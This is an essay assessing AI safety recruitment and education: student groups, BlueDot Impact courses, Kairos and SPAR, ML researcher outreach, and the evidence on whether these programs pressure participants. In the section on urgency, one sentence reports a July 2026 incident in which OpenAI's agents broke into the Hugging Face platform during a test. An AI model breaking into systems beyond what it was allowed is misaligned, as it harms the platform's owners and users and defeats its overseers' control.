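The vote on advertising is an improvement on the 2022 advice to leave existential risk out of publicity. The vote on truthfulness is harder to interpret because the claim combined honesty with tone, so organizers may have objected only to sounding gloomy. Taken literally, though, the vote means that most of them didn't think they should be as truthful as possible with newcomers.

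The vote for exclusive events would have worried Hawking. *AI Safety University Organizing* reports that groups reserved some retreats, reading groups and even social events for members. Clubs can have good reason to do this, since advanced discussions go badly when half the participants are new, but a student who drifts away from the group's activities may no longer be invited to events with her friends.

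By working with AI ethics clubs, AI safety groups could regain some of the disagreement they lose when they separate from effective altruism groups. Members of ethics clubs often care more about bias or surveillance than extinction, and they know enough about AI to argue. But the organizers advised against running joint introductory courses with groups that had a very different focus, so a newcomer might not hear from the ethics club until later.

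The Harvard and MIT groups improved one practice that critics had complained about. All but one of their facilitators had done research on their group's subject, so they could answer objections better than the students who had thanked Hawking's friend and moved on. The groups also held a debate about the risks and benefits of a popular method for training AI systems. But they still ran two retreats that year, which drew 85 attendees in total and had guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. Trevor Levin, who had not yet withdrawn the advice to hold more retreats, helped organize them. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* calls the retreats unusually impactful because several participants at each said they had become much more likely to pursue careers in AI safety.

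The MIT organizer conceded that the new groups had emphasized truth-seeking less than EA groups did, and said that stressing it in an AI safety group felt "slightly unnatural". EA groups are supposed to compare problems, so members are expected to question the importance of AI, but in an AI safety group that question can sound like an objection to the group's existence. An organizer at the University of Southern California found that many members doubted that AI threatened human survival this century, and planned to add more of the argument that it did to the curriculum. That could mean giving doubters a fuller case to examine, or repeating the case until more of them agreed.

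Kairos has changed its approach to personal records and is piloting Talent Commons, a database that organizations can use to share information about program participants and job applicants. Kairos describes it as "consent-first" and says that candidates can see everything in their profiles, add to it or opt out at any time. Hawking had complained that organizers kept notes on private conversations without asking. Kairos's rule is much better, but the database will be shared between organizations, while a student group's notes might never have left the group.

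Kairos may also be checking less carefully how organizers handle disagreement. CEA's interviewers used to put counterarguments to applicants. Kairos says on its 2026 Pathfinder application form that it makes most decisions without a call. An organizer who knows its programs commented on Kairos' funding announcement that it screens strongly for people who "actually care about making AI go well". That could keep out careerists, but people who care about the outcome may still be unable to answer a skeptic.

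### Members who didn't believe strongly enough

*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by Lucy and Josh, gives the fullest account of a single group. They met organizers from other universities at a three-day Global Challenges Project workshop in May 2024, then went home to Vancouver and founded a group at the University of British Columbia. Although the group was independent, they found some of their team by asking around at the university's EA club.

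Lucy and Josh had hoped to get one to three students excited. In the first academic year, about 50 people took part in the group's programs and more than 150 joined its online workspace. They knew of about seven former participants who were now working on AI safety, and thought the group had probably influenced some of them. Josh was still disappointed. He had started the group partly because he believed students gave their careers so little thought that strong arguments about AI risk would redirect many of them.

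The organizers of an introductory course asked participants at the first and last sessions to rate anonymously how far they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 among 22 respondents to 3.69 among 16, and the median was 3.5 both times. This small rise may not mean that anyone changed their mind. If the 16 were all among the original 22, and the six who were missing had averaged about 2.7 at the start, their absence would explain the rise.

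Participants ate dinner together, read and argued for seven weeks, and finished with much the same career plans as before. This is fairly reassuring evidence that the recruiting was not irresistible. It also fits the suggestion from Columbia that weekly discussions change people less than retreats do. A three-day retreat in California had been enough to persuade Lucy and Josh to start a group.

Josh's explanations are less reassuring. Some are practical, including the shortage of jobs, family expectations and money. Another is that "Our members don't believe in the importance of AI safety strongly enough" to study unpaid while applying for work. Josh thought AI had a double-digit chance of causing extinction within a decade and was confused that participants didn't see the urgency. He doesn't list the possibility that they understood the arguments and found them unconvincing.

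To their credit, the organizers published the disappointing numbers and didn't plan to push harder in response. Their successors intended to offer projects, regular one-on-ones and dinners with local people in the field, which would make an AI safety career more practical for anyone who wanted one.

The group defined AI safety broadly and welcomed students who worried about bias, deepfakes and misinformation. They soon outnumbered the students who worried about extinction, and most members wanted to talk more about present-day harms, which the founders hadn't intended. Lucy and Josh advise other organizers who want to focus on catastrophic risks to consider starting small, building a culture around those risks, and expanding afterwards. This is a sensible way to keep a club on its subject, but it also means that newcomers who disagree arrive after the culture is settled, as they did at the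 retreats that critics of EA described.

Other groups also lose most of their newcomers. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* estimates that fewer than 20 percent of people who take one university group's introductory course become engaged members, while over 90 percent of the group's organizers and engaged members took the course. Most participants evidently feel able to leave, but the figures don't show whether they left because they were busy, unconvinced or uncomfortable.

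### Advice to hurry

Urgency has become a larger part of recruiting since the separation. In early 2025, after an OASIS workshop in Berkeley, an organizer advised AI safety groups to plan for the possibility that AI could soon do nearly all remote work, including safety research. The organizer cited a forecaster who gave this a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2027. On that timeline, a student who needs five years of training may finish too late to contribute.

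The resulting advice was for groups to prioritize graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years, run selective courses, and favor small gatherings of people who already knew the subject. It also suggested that groups consider steering technical students towards AI policy if they would need longer to contribute. A commenter thought this underrated undergraduates, since people with little experience had often done some of the best work.

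Organizers can tell students that AI may soon transform the world without pressuring them. If it's true, a student would want to know, and she can read the forecasts and disagree with them. But a short deadline changes how organizers spend their time. Hawking wanted them to be patient with Alice, who takes a while to make up her mind and may decide against them. That patience seems harder to justify if only two years remain. MacAskill had described this danger in a comment on *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, writing that somebody who thinks the end of the world is imminent will see a person who disagrees as useless at best and possibly harmful.

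The organizer who gave the advice knew that urgency could hurt students, who might struggle to keep up with their coursework while fearing that everyone they loved would soon die. The organizer advised leaders to take visible breaks, make real friends and arrange social events unrelated to AI, and suggested that emotional support could become a group's most important function. A frightened student may well need a group like that, but she may also find it harder to leave if its members are the only people she knows who share her fear.

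By 2026, Kairos reported that its most promising participants needed about five to nine months to start having an impact, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. It attributed the change mainly to a stronger sense of urgency. More people were making what it called "highly risky lateral moves", such as dropping out of university to work on AI safety or leaving well-paid jobs to retrain. Kairos didn't say how many had done so, or how many regretted it. This urgency also comes from outside recruiting, since many applicants cited recent events, including the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test.

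Kairos saw the faster conversions as a reason to invest more in students, but faster conversions also leave students less time for second thoughts. The Columbia president took several months after his retreat to decide that he had been wrong about AI safety. By then, a student converting at the new pace might already have left university.

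## Do courses put less pressure on participants?

The Columbia president blamed weekly courses as well as retreats. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, he caricatured the introductory fellowship week by week:

1. You can use your time and money to change the world.
2. Some charities are much better than others.
3. Empathy is nice, so let's empathize with animals.
4. The world might end, and you should take this more seriously than anything so far.
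5. Future people count. If that sounds weird, you should take ideas more seriously.
6. AI is going to kill us all, and you should be working on it.
7. Tell us what you think. If you criticize EA, your facilitator will lecture for a few minutes.
8. Go to a conference, a retreat and the San Francisco Bay Area.

He admitted that he was exaggerating, but thought this was close to how the course went under an inexperienced, excited organizer.

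Building on earlier ideas puts pressure on participants when the group treats each week's claim as settled before starting on the next. The order alone doesn't do this, since most courses start with easy ideas and build on them. Suppose Ines thinks the claim in week four has a 70 percent chance of being right, and gives the claims in weeks five and six the same chance if the earlier ones are right. Her estimates imply about a 34 percent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) that all three are right. But if nobody returns to her earlier doubts, she may reach week eight feeling 70 percent sure of all three.

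The facilitator's lecture makes disagreement unpleasant in the week set aside for it, although the Columbia president conceded that the facilitator was sometimes right. The last week then leads straight to events, with nothing comparable for participants who prefer global health. The president thought these participants might wrongly conclude that EA had no place for them. The members who stayed would be those who had accepted what weeks four to six taught, and some of them would presumably lead the next fellowship.

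### From AGI Safety Fundamentals to BlueDot Impact

A course can avoid part of this problem by naming its subject at the start. AGI Safety Fundamentals was a discussion course about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It came out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021, and its organizers founded a nonprofit, BlueDot Impact, the next year. By 2026, according to its *About us* page, BlueDot Impact had raised $71 million, and over 10,000 people had taken its free courses on AI and biosecurity. Many student groups based their own courses on its syllabi.

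People who sign up for a course on AI safety know in advance that it will cover AI. But the organizers of the 2022 course wanted to motivate participants to work in the field as well as teach them about it. Richard Ngo, who later objected to judging student groups by job placements, designed the curriculum. One participant wished it had included more counterarguments to the classic case for AI risk.

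Motivating participants was still a goal two years later, and Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, rated BlueDot's performance on it as okay but not excellent. Jones wrote that a common failure was that participants didn't grasp the impact of catastrophic risks or misunderstood which parts of AI safety "we think people should be motivated to work on". By that standard, it would look like a teaching failure if a participant understood the arguments and still preferred to work on bias.

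In 2022, BlueDot's facilitators had a few open-ended prompts, which left them plenty of room to lecture. For the 2024 course, the *Template Session Plan* gave them activities to copy into their group's shared document. In some, participants studied different material and then taught it to each other. The activities left most of the talking to participants, unlike the scripts Hawking disliked, so a zealous facilitator had fewer chances to dominate the discussion.

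### Could participants explain the argument?

In August 2023, soon after the Columbia post, another forum post suggested ways to improve epistemics in AI safety outreach. Its author had drafted it the previous December, when student groups and workshops were multiplying, and worried that field builders had little reason to check their arguments as long as people joined. Many field builders weren't experts in AI safety or machine learning. They might tell newcomers that some percentage of researchers expected a catastrophe, without mentioning how widely experts disagreed. Participants could then skim the readings, sense which answer was supposed to be correct, and leave believing a conclusion they couldn't defend.

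The author suggested reading the texts during the session, so that everybody had the arguments in front of them. A facilitator could open the discussion by asking someone to summarize an argument, then check whether participants could make a strong case for or against it. Facilitators should invite disagreement and push back on weak ideas, but they shouldn't aim to persuade. The author thought rationality workshops might help too, if they taught people to reason and weren't a way to get them to accept unconventional ideas.

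Restating an argument protects a participant from agreeing with something she hasn't understood, but she can restate it correctly and still feel unable to disagree. Making the case against the argument is more useful, because everyone in the room hears a serious objection and nobody has to risk her standing by raising it. The suggestion about persuasion has a gap. The author wanted organizers to put their effort into helping motivated people apply for opportunities, but the Columbia president had done that with the two students who chose AI safety, and he came to regret it.

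The post also listed reasons this might matter less than it seemed. People may be able to do useful work without their own view of why AI safety matters, and more scrutiny could leave some too confused to do anything. That is a fair point about research output, but it doesn't help a student who is about to change her career because of arguments she only half understands.

Organizers at the 2024 workshop on how to run groups voted nine to two for reading during sessions, mostly because participants didn't read carefully at home. BlueDot Impact still expects people to prepare. In August 2026, one of its facilitators described asking unprepared participants to reschedule, after finding that they disrupted sessions even when they only listened. At Lens Academy, another provider, a participant had to write down everything they could recall from a reading before looking at it again. *Reflections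 on Lens Academy AI Risk Fundamentals*, the participant's account, praises this exercise for making reading active, though it tests memory more than judgment.

### Skills and projects

Others wanted groups to spend less time on discussion. In 2022, a former head of marketing for Columbia's EA group recalled that an attractive poster inviting students to talk about AI had brought in applicants, but not talented machine learning students. The marketer thought those students would rather build their careers than have philosophical conversations, and proposed copying ML @ Berkeley, a club whose roughly 50 members each spent 15 hours a week on courses and projects, some of which became published papers. Members were unpaid, and the club accepted only about 7 percent of applicants. Organizers at the University of Southern California were already trying a curriculum with many technical projects,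 and attracted 30 students with strong backgrounds in their first semester.

If Ines spends a semester in a club like this learning to train models and then decides that AI safety is overrated, she still has the skills and perhaps a paper. So she has less reason to hide her doubts than a student whose main reward is the group's approval.

An organizer in Oxford worried about this freedom because, if projects came first, the group might train people who only wanted to make AI more capable. Oxford therefore put the discussion course before the research. The marketer suggested a technical training course instead, during which organizers could gauge how much participants cared about safety. Talking about AI risk at social events and inviting safety researchers to dinner "might do most of the work". A student could then join for the coding and absorb the group's opinions over dinner, where nobody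 assigns an opposing reading. This would make the pressure harder to see and might not reduce it.

A broad invitation can have a similar effect, as it did at a newer group at the University of Buenos Aires. Its organizers didn't emphasize catastrophe at first and let the course materials introduce it gradually. A physics professor who came to learn about reducing bias in her research hadn't known what the course would cover, and found the subject much bigger than she had expected. She evidently didn't mind, since she became a regular.

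Technical bootcamps, which teach the engineering skills that safety research needs, make their requirements more explicit. TARA, one such program, took a bond of 150 Australian dollars from each participant and, according to *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline*, returned $165 to anyone who attended at least 10 of the 14 in-person sessions and finished a project. The bond openly put pressure on participants, but they agreed to it in advance and could earn the money back whatever they believed about AI.

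Mentored research goes further by giving newcomers a real problem to work on. In the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), which Kairos runs, experienced researchers supervise participants' projects. Kairos received 6,000 applications for SPAR's latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Most applicants have presumably already decided that the field interests them, so they need less persuading. A good supervisor also judges whether an experiment works, which doesn't depend on how likely the student thinks human extinction is. But students need recommendations and places are scarce, so few would want to seem uncommitted.

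Students also need to know whether the training is likely to lead to a job. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 programs by an evaluation specialist, cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programs in 2026. Żurek thought the field was mainly short of senior mentors, experienced operators, people who build the field and grantmakers. Someone leaving university to become a junior researcher should hear this along with the case for urgency.

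### A current syllabus

BlueDot Impact's Frontier AI Governance course is about how governments and companies should control the most advanced AI systems. Participants take it in groups of about eight, for 25 hours over either five weeks or five days. The table compares it with the old fellowship, using the Columbia president's account for the last session.

| | Introductory fellowship | Frontier AI Governance |
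|---|---|---|
| Opposing readings | A week on where EA might be wrong, near the end | Critics assigned alongside the proposals they criticize |
| Assessed understanding | Multiple-choice exit survey in CEA's online version | Written positions and briefs |
| Last session | Apply for conferences and retreats | Write a career plan, then invite objections |
| Provider's measure of success | Highly engaged EAs | Graduates in "impactful roles" |

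The course is much better than the fellowship at giving participants material to disagree with. In BlueDot Impact's *When, if ever, should frontier development be slowed*, participants read a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies in favor of developing ways to pace AI progress, and a draft treaty to prevent superintelligence. They also read Nora Belrose's argument that a pause would backfire, and an essay by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on when superintelligence should arrive for the sake of people alive today. They then write roughly a page on their own position. They can defend continued development, but any position must answer the strongest objection from Belrose or Bostrom and explain where they are least sure.

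Another unit includes a challenge to the course's own approach. Most of the readings in BlueDot Impact's *Grappling with the Intelligence Explosion* assume that the problem is who controls AI, but Michael Nielsen, in one of the essays, thinks the deeper danger is the power that scientific understanding gives to anyone who has it. The person who wrote the reading notes gives opinions freely but labels them, so participants can tell the source's argument from the teacher's. For example, after applying one of Ngo's essays to governance, the writer points out that this interpretation isn't Ngo's.

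These debates are mainly about what to do as AI becomes extremely powerful, so they offer less to a participant who doubts that it will. In BlueDot Impact's *Exercise*, participants must assume that AI is already improving faster than institutions can follow, then find where their favorite policy first fails, though they must also say what they would change if progress proved slower. The course is also unfinished. BlueDot Impact's *The Proposal Landscape* marks three of its five contested questions as works in progress.

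BlueDot recommends taking its introductory course, AGI Strategy, first, so people may meet these critics only after they have formed an opinion. An earlier outline of the course, in BlueDot Impact's *Start Contributing*, had no item on objections. The current outline, in BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, is an improvement. It has an item on objections, followed by the participant's own assessment of the situation, and both come before the unit on contributing.

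The advertising is more one-sided. BlueDot Impact describes AGI Strategy as a launchpad for an AI safety career and says it cares more about "what you'll do next" than about applicants' CVs. It quotes four leaders in business and government on how powerful or dangerous AI could become, but nobody who doubts these claims. BlueDot Impact rejects more than half of applicants. If it chooses those who seem readiest to act, the discussions will include fewer people like Alice, however good the readings are.

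### Planning first, objections second

The last unit of the governance course requires more of participants than the fellowship did. In BlueDot Impact's *Finding Your Leverage Point*, participants write down what they now believe, how confident they are, and which two or three uncertainties could change their minds. They also consider whether they need a stable income or have only five hours a week. Unlike the fellowship's organizers, BlueDot doesn't assume that everyone's next step is the same conference.

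Participants then answer questions meant to "make you stop hedging". With a gun to your head, what one thing would you work on for the next six months? If it were 2030, an AI catastrophe had happened and you were about to die, what would you wish you had started today? Participants choose an action for the next 30 days, draw up a six-month plan and share the document with their group. They don't ask the group, their friends or an AI model for the strongest argument that the plan is wrong until after they have shared it.

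Ines may well benefit from having to decide. But earlier in the exercise she was listing uncertainties that could change her mind, and now she has to imagine dying because she did too little. This kind of urgency makes a tactic a form of pressure, because the scene would be just as vivid if the risk were tiny. She also hears the objections when she already has a plan to defend in front of her group. To its credit, BlueDot asks the critics to consider whether the work matters at all. She would find it easier to listen to them if they spoke before she made the 30-day promise.

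The five-day version has the same content as the five-week version but leaves participants even less time, only a few evenings, to look for counterarguments or talk to friends who aren't taking the course. The Columbia president had made a similar complaint about his five-day retreat.

BlueDot has tried to make an intensive event more balanced. BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* describes a residential experiment that brought 24 people to Berkeley from August 31 to September 3, 2026. Participants read primary sources during the program and debated from positions that the organizers assigned. Someone who is known to have been assigned to argue against AI risk can argue well without seeming disloyal. Assigned debates and scheduled reading address the complaints about retreats more directly than any other change in these courses. Participants still finished the week by drafting career memos and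 getting feedback on their plans.

### What the career figures leave out

BlueDot Impact describes its mission as building "the workforce that protects humanity". In *Startup studio*, it estimated that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and said this should rise to 100,000 by 2030. That goal gives BlueDot a strong reason to count career changes, and it advertises that 25 percent of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* points out that BlueDot doesn't define such roles, give the number of graduates or explain how it got the figure.

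BlueDot published a more detailed count for its 2022 course. Of the 342 people it accepted, 18 already worked on AI safety. By early 2024, 123 of them (36 percent) did so roughly full-time. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not have been working on AI safety without the course. By its estimate, the course therefore redirected at most about 6 percent of the people it accepted, though it may have helped others enter the field sooner.

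If most participants already wanted the career, BlueDot can't take full credit for the outcome or be accused of pushing them all into it. Pressure remains a concern for the small group who changed direction and for people who felt pushed and left.

Completion figures provide little information about the second group. Jones reported that in the June 2024 course, 67 percent attended the eighth session and 50 percent submitted a project. The third who missed session eight may have been busy, bored or put off. BlueDot also breaks up groups with poor attendance so that the remaining participants have engaged peers. This makes discussions livelier, but a doubter who stays may end up among increasingly committed people. TARA's final survey had a perfect response rate because it covered only the 19 people who completed the program.

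Figures on beliefs are even scarcer. One exception is the course in Vancouver, where career intentions barely changed. Two participants in other courses described larger changes, though their accounts don't show what usually happens. One wrote that their estimate of the chance of doom had risen from 10 to 50 percent after three sessions of an AI safety course, the last of them on hypothetical catastrophes. The other said a course had made them much more motivated, but couldn't separate its influence from that of recent events in AI.

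The audit found that none of the 17 programs, which also included SPAR and the bootcamp ARENA, had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. MATS, a research fellowship and one of the more open programs, found that 30 percent of its alumni would have come without a stipend, which suggests that many were determined to enter the field. Kairos believes its programs were mainly responsible for a large fraction of the roughly 80 careers it counted, partly because many of those people had dealt only with Kairos. It estimates that newcomers need five to nine months to have an impact, but this covers only the most promising participants, perhaps the top tenth in SPAR.

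The auditor proposed comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed. Programs already score their applicants, and those just above and just below the cutoff are probably similar, so a later difference in their careers would mostly be due to the program. Most cohorts are too small for this comparison on their own, but several programs could pool their data if applicants consented. One commenter wanted MATS to go further and choose among its best applicants at random. Someone from MATS replied that AGI was probably only a few years away, and that accepting even slightly weaker fellows would be too great a loss.

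Either study would measure whether a program changes careers, which it could do through good teaching or by pressuring participants. To tell the difference, BlueDot would need to ask people who dropped out why they left, and ask people who changed careers, a year later, whether they would make the same choice again.

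## Does outreach by machine learning researchers work better?

The usual student route was a poor fit for established researchers. In 2022, some people trying to interest machine learning researchers in AI risk concluded that this audience needed to hear about it from people with standing in the field, who could explain it in its own terms. A well-prepared outsider could do the job if only the wording matters, but if the speaker's standing matters too, recruiters will depend on a fairly small number of respected researchers.

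### A doctoral student talks to his colleagues

Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany, had between 100 and 200 conversations about AI safety with academics, most of them also doctoral students. That count, from *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022), includes everything from short chats to invited talks. Nobody funded the work. At a meeting of roughly 150 European ML students, he and Nikos Bosse stood beside a poster they had made in about an hour, which read "AI safety introduction – questions welcome".

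People were more open than he had expected. Most let him make his case, and many asked how they could contribute. But they took him less seriously when he began with human extinction. He understood why, since he is skeptical himself when someone says that fertilizer overuse will end civilization and he can't picture how. It worked better to start with technical problems, such as the fact that nobody can see clearly how AI models reach their answers. He might ask a colleague to think about how good GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already was, then imagine a similar system ten years later that nobody understood or could control.

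Hobbhahn at first tried to convince people. Most conversations then felt like failures, because hardly anyone changes their life after one chat. He was also less willing to listen to criticism of something he had assumed was true. He switched to explaining why some people work on AI safety and letting listeners draw their own conclusions. He compared being on the receiving end of the older approach to a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses. Hawking had given student organizers much the same advice five months earlier.

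The academics also pointed him to research he hadn't known about on interpretability, which studies what happens inside AI models, and on robustness, which studies how well models perform on unfamiliar inputs. They noticed when he skipped a step in his reasoning. A student facilitator who thanks a newcomer for an objection and moves on doesn't learn in this way.

Even people who agreed with Hobbhahn that the problem was serious rarely did anything different afterwards. Doctoral students need publications, and they knew that other academics might not take AI safety seriously. He therefore suggested small steps from their existing work, such as moving from general research on neural networks to interpretability, and sent them papers because they tended to ignore blog posts. Many preferred to describe what they were already doing as safety research, which Hobbhahn admitted he had also done.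 He still thought the conversations were worthwhile because academics who never switch fields will review papers, teach students and help decide what gets funded.

He had nothing to compare his results with. The conversations had become much easier over about three years, but he had also become more senior and better at explaining, and AI had improved. Professors and postdoctoral researchers were the most dismissive, though he had met only a handful of professors. He suggested this was because their status depended on their current research, they had seen earlier waves of hype fade, and he was much junior to them. If the last explanation is right, working in ML isn't enough to make someone a good messenger. A professor may want to hear from another professor, even though a doctoral student has standing with other doctoral students.

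### What 28 researchers thought of the readings

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, December 2022) reported a small pilot study of introductory essays and talks. Gates and Burns randomly selected researchers with papers at three leading ML conferences in 2021. About 28 of them rated eight items from 1 to 7 on how much they liked and agreed with each one and how informative it was. The table gives the combined ranking and each item's author's background at the time.

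| Rank | Author and title | Background | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, "More Is Different for AI" | ML professor | How AI systems can change in kind as they grow |
| 2 | Vael Gates, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | Cognitive scientist | The case for concern, and what AI researchers said about it |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | Language-processing researcher | An appeal to colleagues |
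| 4 | John Schulman, "Frequent arguments about alignment" | ML researcher at OpenAI | Common misconceptions |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | AI professor | A concise overview |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, "Current work in AI Alignment" | Alignment researcher | Research directions |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | Analyst at Open Philanthropy | How trained models could become dangerous |
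| 8 | Joseph Carlsmith, "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | Philosopher at Open Philanthropy | The case that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe |

Alignment, which appears in several titles, means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Steinhardt's essays ranked first for liking, agreement and informativeness. Carlsmith's talk ranked last for liking and informativeness, and both it and Cotra's essay were in the bottom group for agreement. Readers didn't like Cotra's essay much, but they found it about as informative as Schulman's and Russell's pieces.

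The order of the two best-liked items is uncertain. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for liking and Gates 5.4, and a commenter calculated that a gap at least that large would arise about 29 percent of the time if readers really liked the two equally. The calculation treated the ratings as coming from two separate groups, although the same people rated both. A better test would use the difference between each reader's two scores.

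The pieces by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith were at the bottom of the ranking, although people in EA liked them and Gates and Burns thought they were great. A recruiter who passes on whatever persuaded her would probably have chosen one of these three. In written comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence, realism and more material from AI researchers, and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

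### Was it the author or the argument?

The study doesn't establish that ML researchers listen to other ML researchers, because participants saw the authors' names and the works differed in much more than who wrote them. The ones by ML researchers tended to be more technical and less philosophical, and some made weaker claims. Steinhardt hardly discussed AI risk until the last of the four posts that participants read, while Carlsmith argued directly that AI could cause a catastrophe. One commenter on the study pointed out that an article that didn't discuss AI risk at all could have won.

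Everyone also received the readings in the same order, with Carlsmith straight after Steinhardt and Gates near the end. Someone new to the subject might react differently to Carlsmith if they had read something gentler first.

Gates came second, although they weren't an ML researcher. Their doctorate was in neuroscience, with a focus on computational models of social behavior, according to Stanford HAI's *Vael Gates* (2021). Readers preferred Gates's talk to works by Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook. Unlike Steinhardt, Gates also spent much of the talk on alignment and the danger of extinction. So a speaker could do well without a career in ML, even when discussing extinction.

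Gates had other advantages. *Risks from Advanced AI* (Gates, 2022) describes the talk as aimed at computer scientists. Part of it covered what about 100 AI researchers had said about these arguments in interviews with Gates, so the audience heard colleagues' objections as well as the case for concern. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates thought an interviewer probably had to be "in-group" to some degree, and believed that a post at Stanford and some AI work at Berkeley had helped. Gates was also running the survey and hadn't yet paid the participants, so they might have wanted to be polite, although Gates noted that they were happy to criticize things in their comments.

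Hobbhahn found that detailed explanations of how deep learning could go wrong, like Cotra's, usually went over well in conversation, whereas Cotra's essay came second to last in the survey. His listeners could interrupt him and knew him as someone from their own field, and many were early in their careers. Any of these differences could explain the better reception, but that reception suggests that ML researchers didn't simply find the argument hopeless.

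One commenter proposed giving researchers the same articles with the authors' names swapped. Suppose four groups each read one essay under one name. They rate a technical essay 5.5 under an ML professor's name and 5 under a philosopher's, and a philosophical essay 4.5 under the professor's name and 4 under the philosopher's. The professor's name would then add half a point to the rating, and the technical essay would add a full point. To avoid deceiving anyone, the experimenters could remove the names for half the readers, or use an essay that a professor and a philosopher had written together and name only one of them to each reader.

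Gates doubted they would have the time, money or access to researchers for such a test. They thought the survey, Hobbhahn's account and many anecdotes had already established that status mattered. That is plausible, especially since participants asked to hear from AI researchers, but neither the survey nor Hobbhahn's conversations can show how much status matters.

Several commenters asked how much each reading had changed people's minds. The agreement score doesn't measure this, because readers may agree most with what they already believed. A researcher who enjoyed Steinhardt's essays might not do anything differently, while one who disliked Carlsmith's talk might still be thinking about it a month later.

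A more basic objection was that the study seemed to assume the arguments were right and only needed better presentation. The commenter found it suspicious that people in EA gave so little intellectual credit to ML researchers who disagreed. Gates replied that they had also studied researchers' reasons, in the interviews. But Gates wasn't surprised by the disagreement, because researchers have different goals, and a selfish person might rationally keep working on AI even if the risk were high. Different goals could explain why researchers who accept the arguments don't change jobs, but not why others think the arguments are wrong.

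### How long to wait before mentioning extinction

If researchers prefer essays that barely mention extinction, recruiters may be tempted to leave the topic out. In the discussion of the survey, a commenter named Kaj suggested starting with claims that fit what a researcher already believes and letting her work out the implications. Kaj thought she might be more receptive to the case for extinction risk a few months later, or reach that conclusion on her own. Another commenter found this frightening, because the technique would work just as well for a false conclusion.

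Kaj replied that he had never suggested saying anything untrue, and that he would welcome the same treatment from people who thought AI posed no such risk. He thought it was more respectful to direct someone's attention to a topic than to push them towards a conclusion, since they could think about the topic and disagree. This defense is reasonable as long as the listener knows what the speaker believes. If the speaker hides his view, the listener can't ask for his reasons or look up the replies to them.

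Hobbhahn usually mentioned extinction eventually, but his rule was not to start with it. When a reader noted that even his poster referred to "catastrophic outcomes", Hobbhahn explained that many conversations reached the subject after about half an hour. He thought it helped to admit that experts were very uncertain. Another commenter warned that avoiding the subject would let academics keep assuming that AI safety meant fairness or self-driving cars, a confusion Hobbhahn had complained about.

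An academic who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members adjusted the argument to each listener's politics. Left-leaning colleagues responded to concerns about bias and unemployment, and libertarians to concerns about censorship and military misuse. Conservatives were often surprisingly open to talk of extinction, which suggests that the dislike Hobbhahn encountered isn't universal. Choosing examples that a listener cares about is good teaching, but a speaker who worries mainly about extinction misleads colleagues if he lets each of them believe that their issue is his main worry.

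Gates's interviews were less open about their purpose. The invitation emails offered researchers payment for an interview about how they saw AI and the future of their field. Gates later said the emails "notably didn't mention AI safety". People running studies often keep invitations general to avoid attracting only those with strong opinions, and Gates did ask interviewees about the risks of AI. But Gates also presented reasons to worry and sent them further resources afterwards, so people who had agreed to take part in a study received some outreach as well.

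In the introduction to the interview transcripts, Gates worried that young people in EA sometimes imagined researchers as "influenceable proto-EAs". Gates thought established people would need a real dialogue before they changed their minds, because they had more developed views of the world to fit new ideas into.

### Arkose's 311 calls

Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that arranged one-on-one video or phone calls about AI safety with experienced ML professionals. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff spoke to 311 of them, including professors and research engineers, in calls averaging 37 minutes. The staff introduced the risks, looked for research related to the person's expertise and suggested next steps, such as jobs or grants. Arkose could also put people in touch with 41 advisers who were AI safety experts, so it didn't have to rely on its staff's standing alone.

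Arkose's main result was that 78 percent of participants who gave feedback right after their first call said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52 percent of participants gave this feedback, or about 162 people, of whom about 126 said yes. The share among all participants could be anywhere from 41 percent, if nobody else felt the same, to almost 90 percent, if everybody else did. It may well be below 78 percent, because people who found the call useless were probably less inclined to fill in a form.

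Arkose surveyed people immediately after they had spent half an hour with someone friendly and helpful, so they could report feeling encouraged but hadn't yet had time to do anything. Surveys on the last day of a student retreat have the same weakness. Arkose also sent a form six months later and reported that people had taken a variety of concrete actions. When a reader asked whether it had tracked career changes or publications, Arkose said it was being cautious about privacy and couldn't easily share individual successes.

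"Accelerated" can also describe a small change. In a fundraising appeal, Arkose said that bringing forward a senior researcher's involvement by one to three months would be a great outcome. Some participants had come from 80,000 Hours or the MATS research fellowship and were already looking for a way into the field, so a call could save them time without changing their direction.

The best test of outreach to outsiders is the 179 calls Arkose held with people it found by emailing researchers who had published at major ML conferences. Arkose judged that 46 percent of them, about 80 people, had known nothing about AI safety and that another 25 percent had known little. It didn't publish this group's feedback separately. If most of the group had said that the call brought them closer to working on AI safety, that would be much better evidence than the combined figure.

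Even these people were unusually willing to talk. Arkose emailed 200 to 500 ML professionals a week, and 2.3 percent responded. An email is easy to ignore, so this method put very little pressure on people, but it doesn't show what the other 97.7 percent thought. They may have been uninterested, put off or busy.

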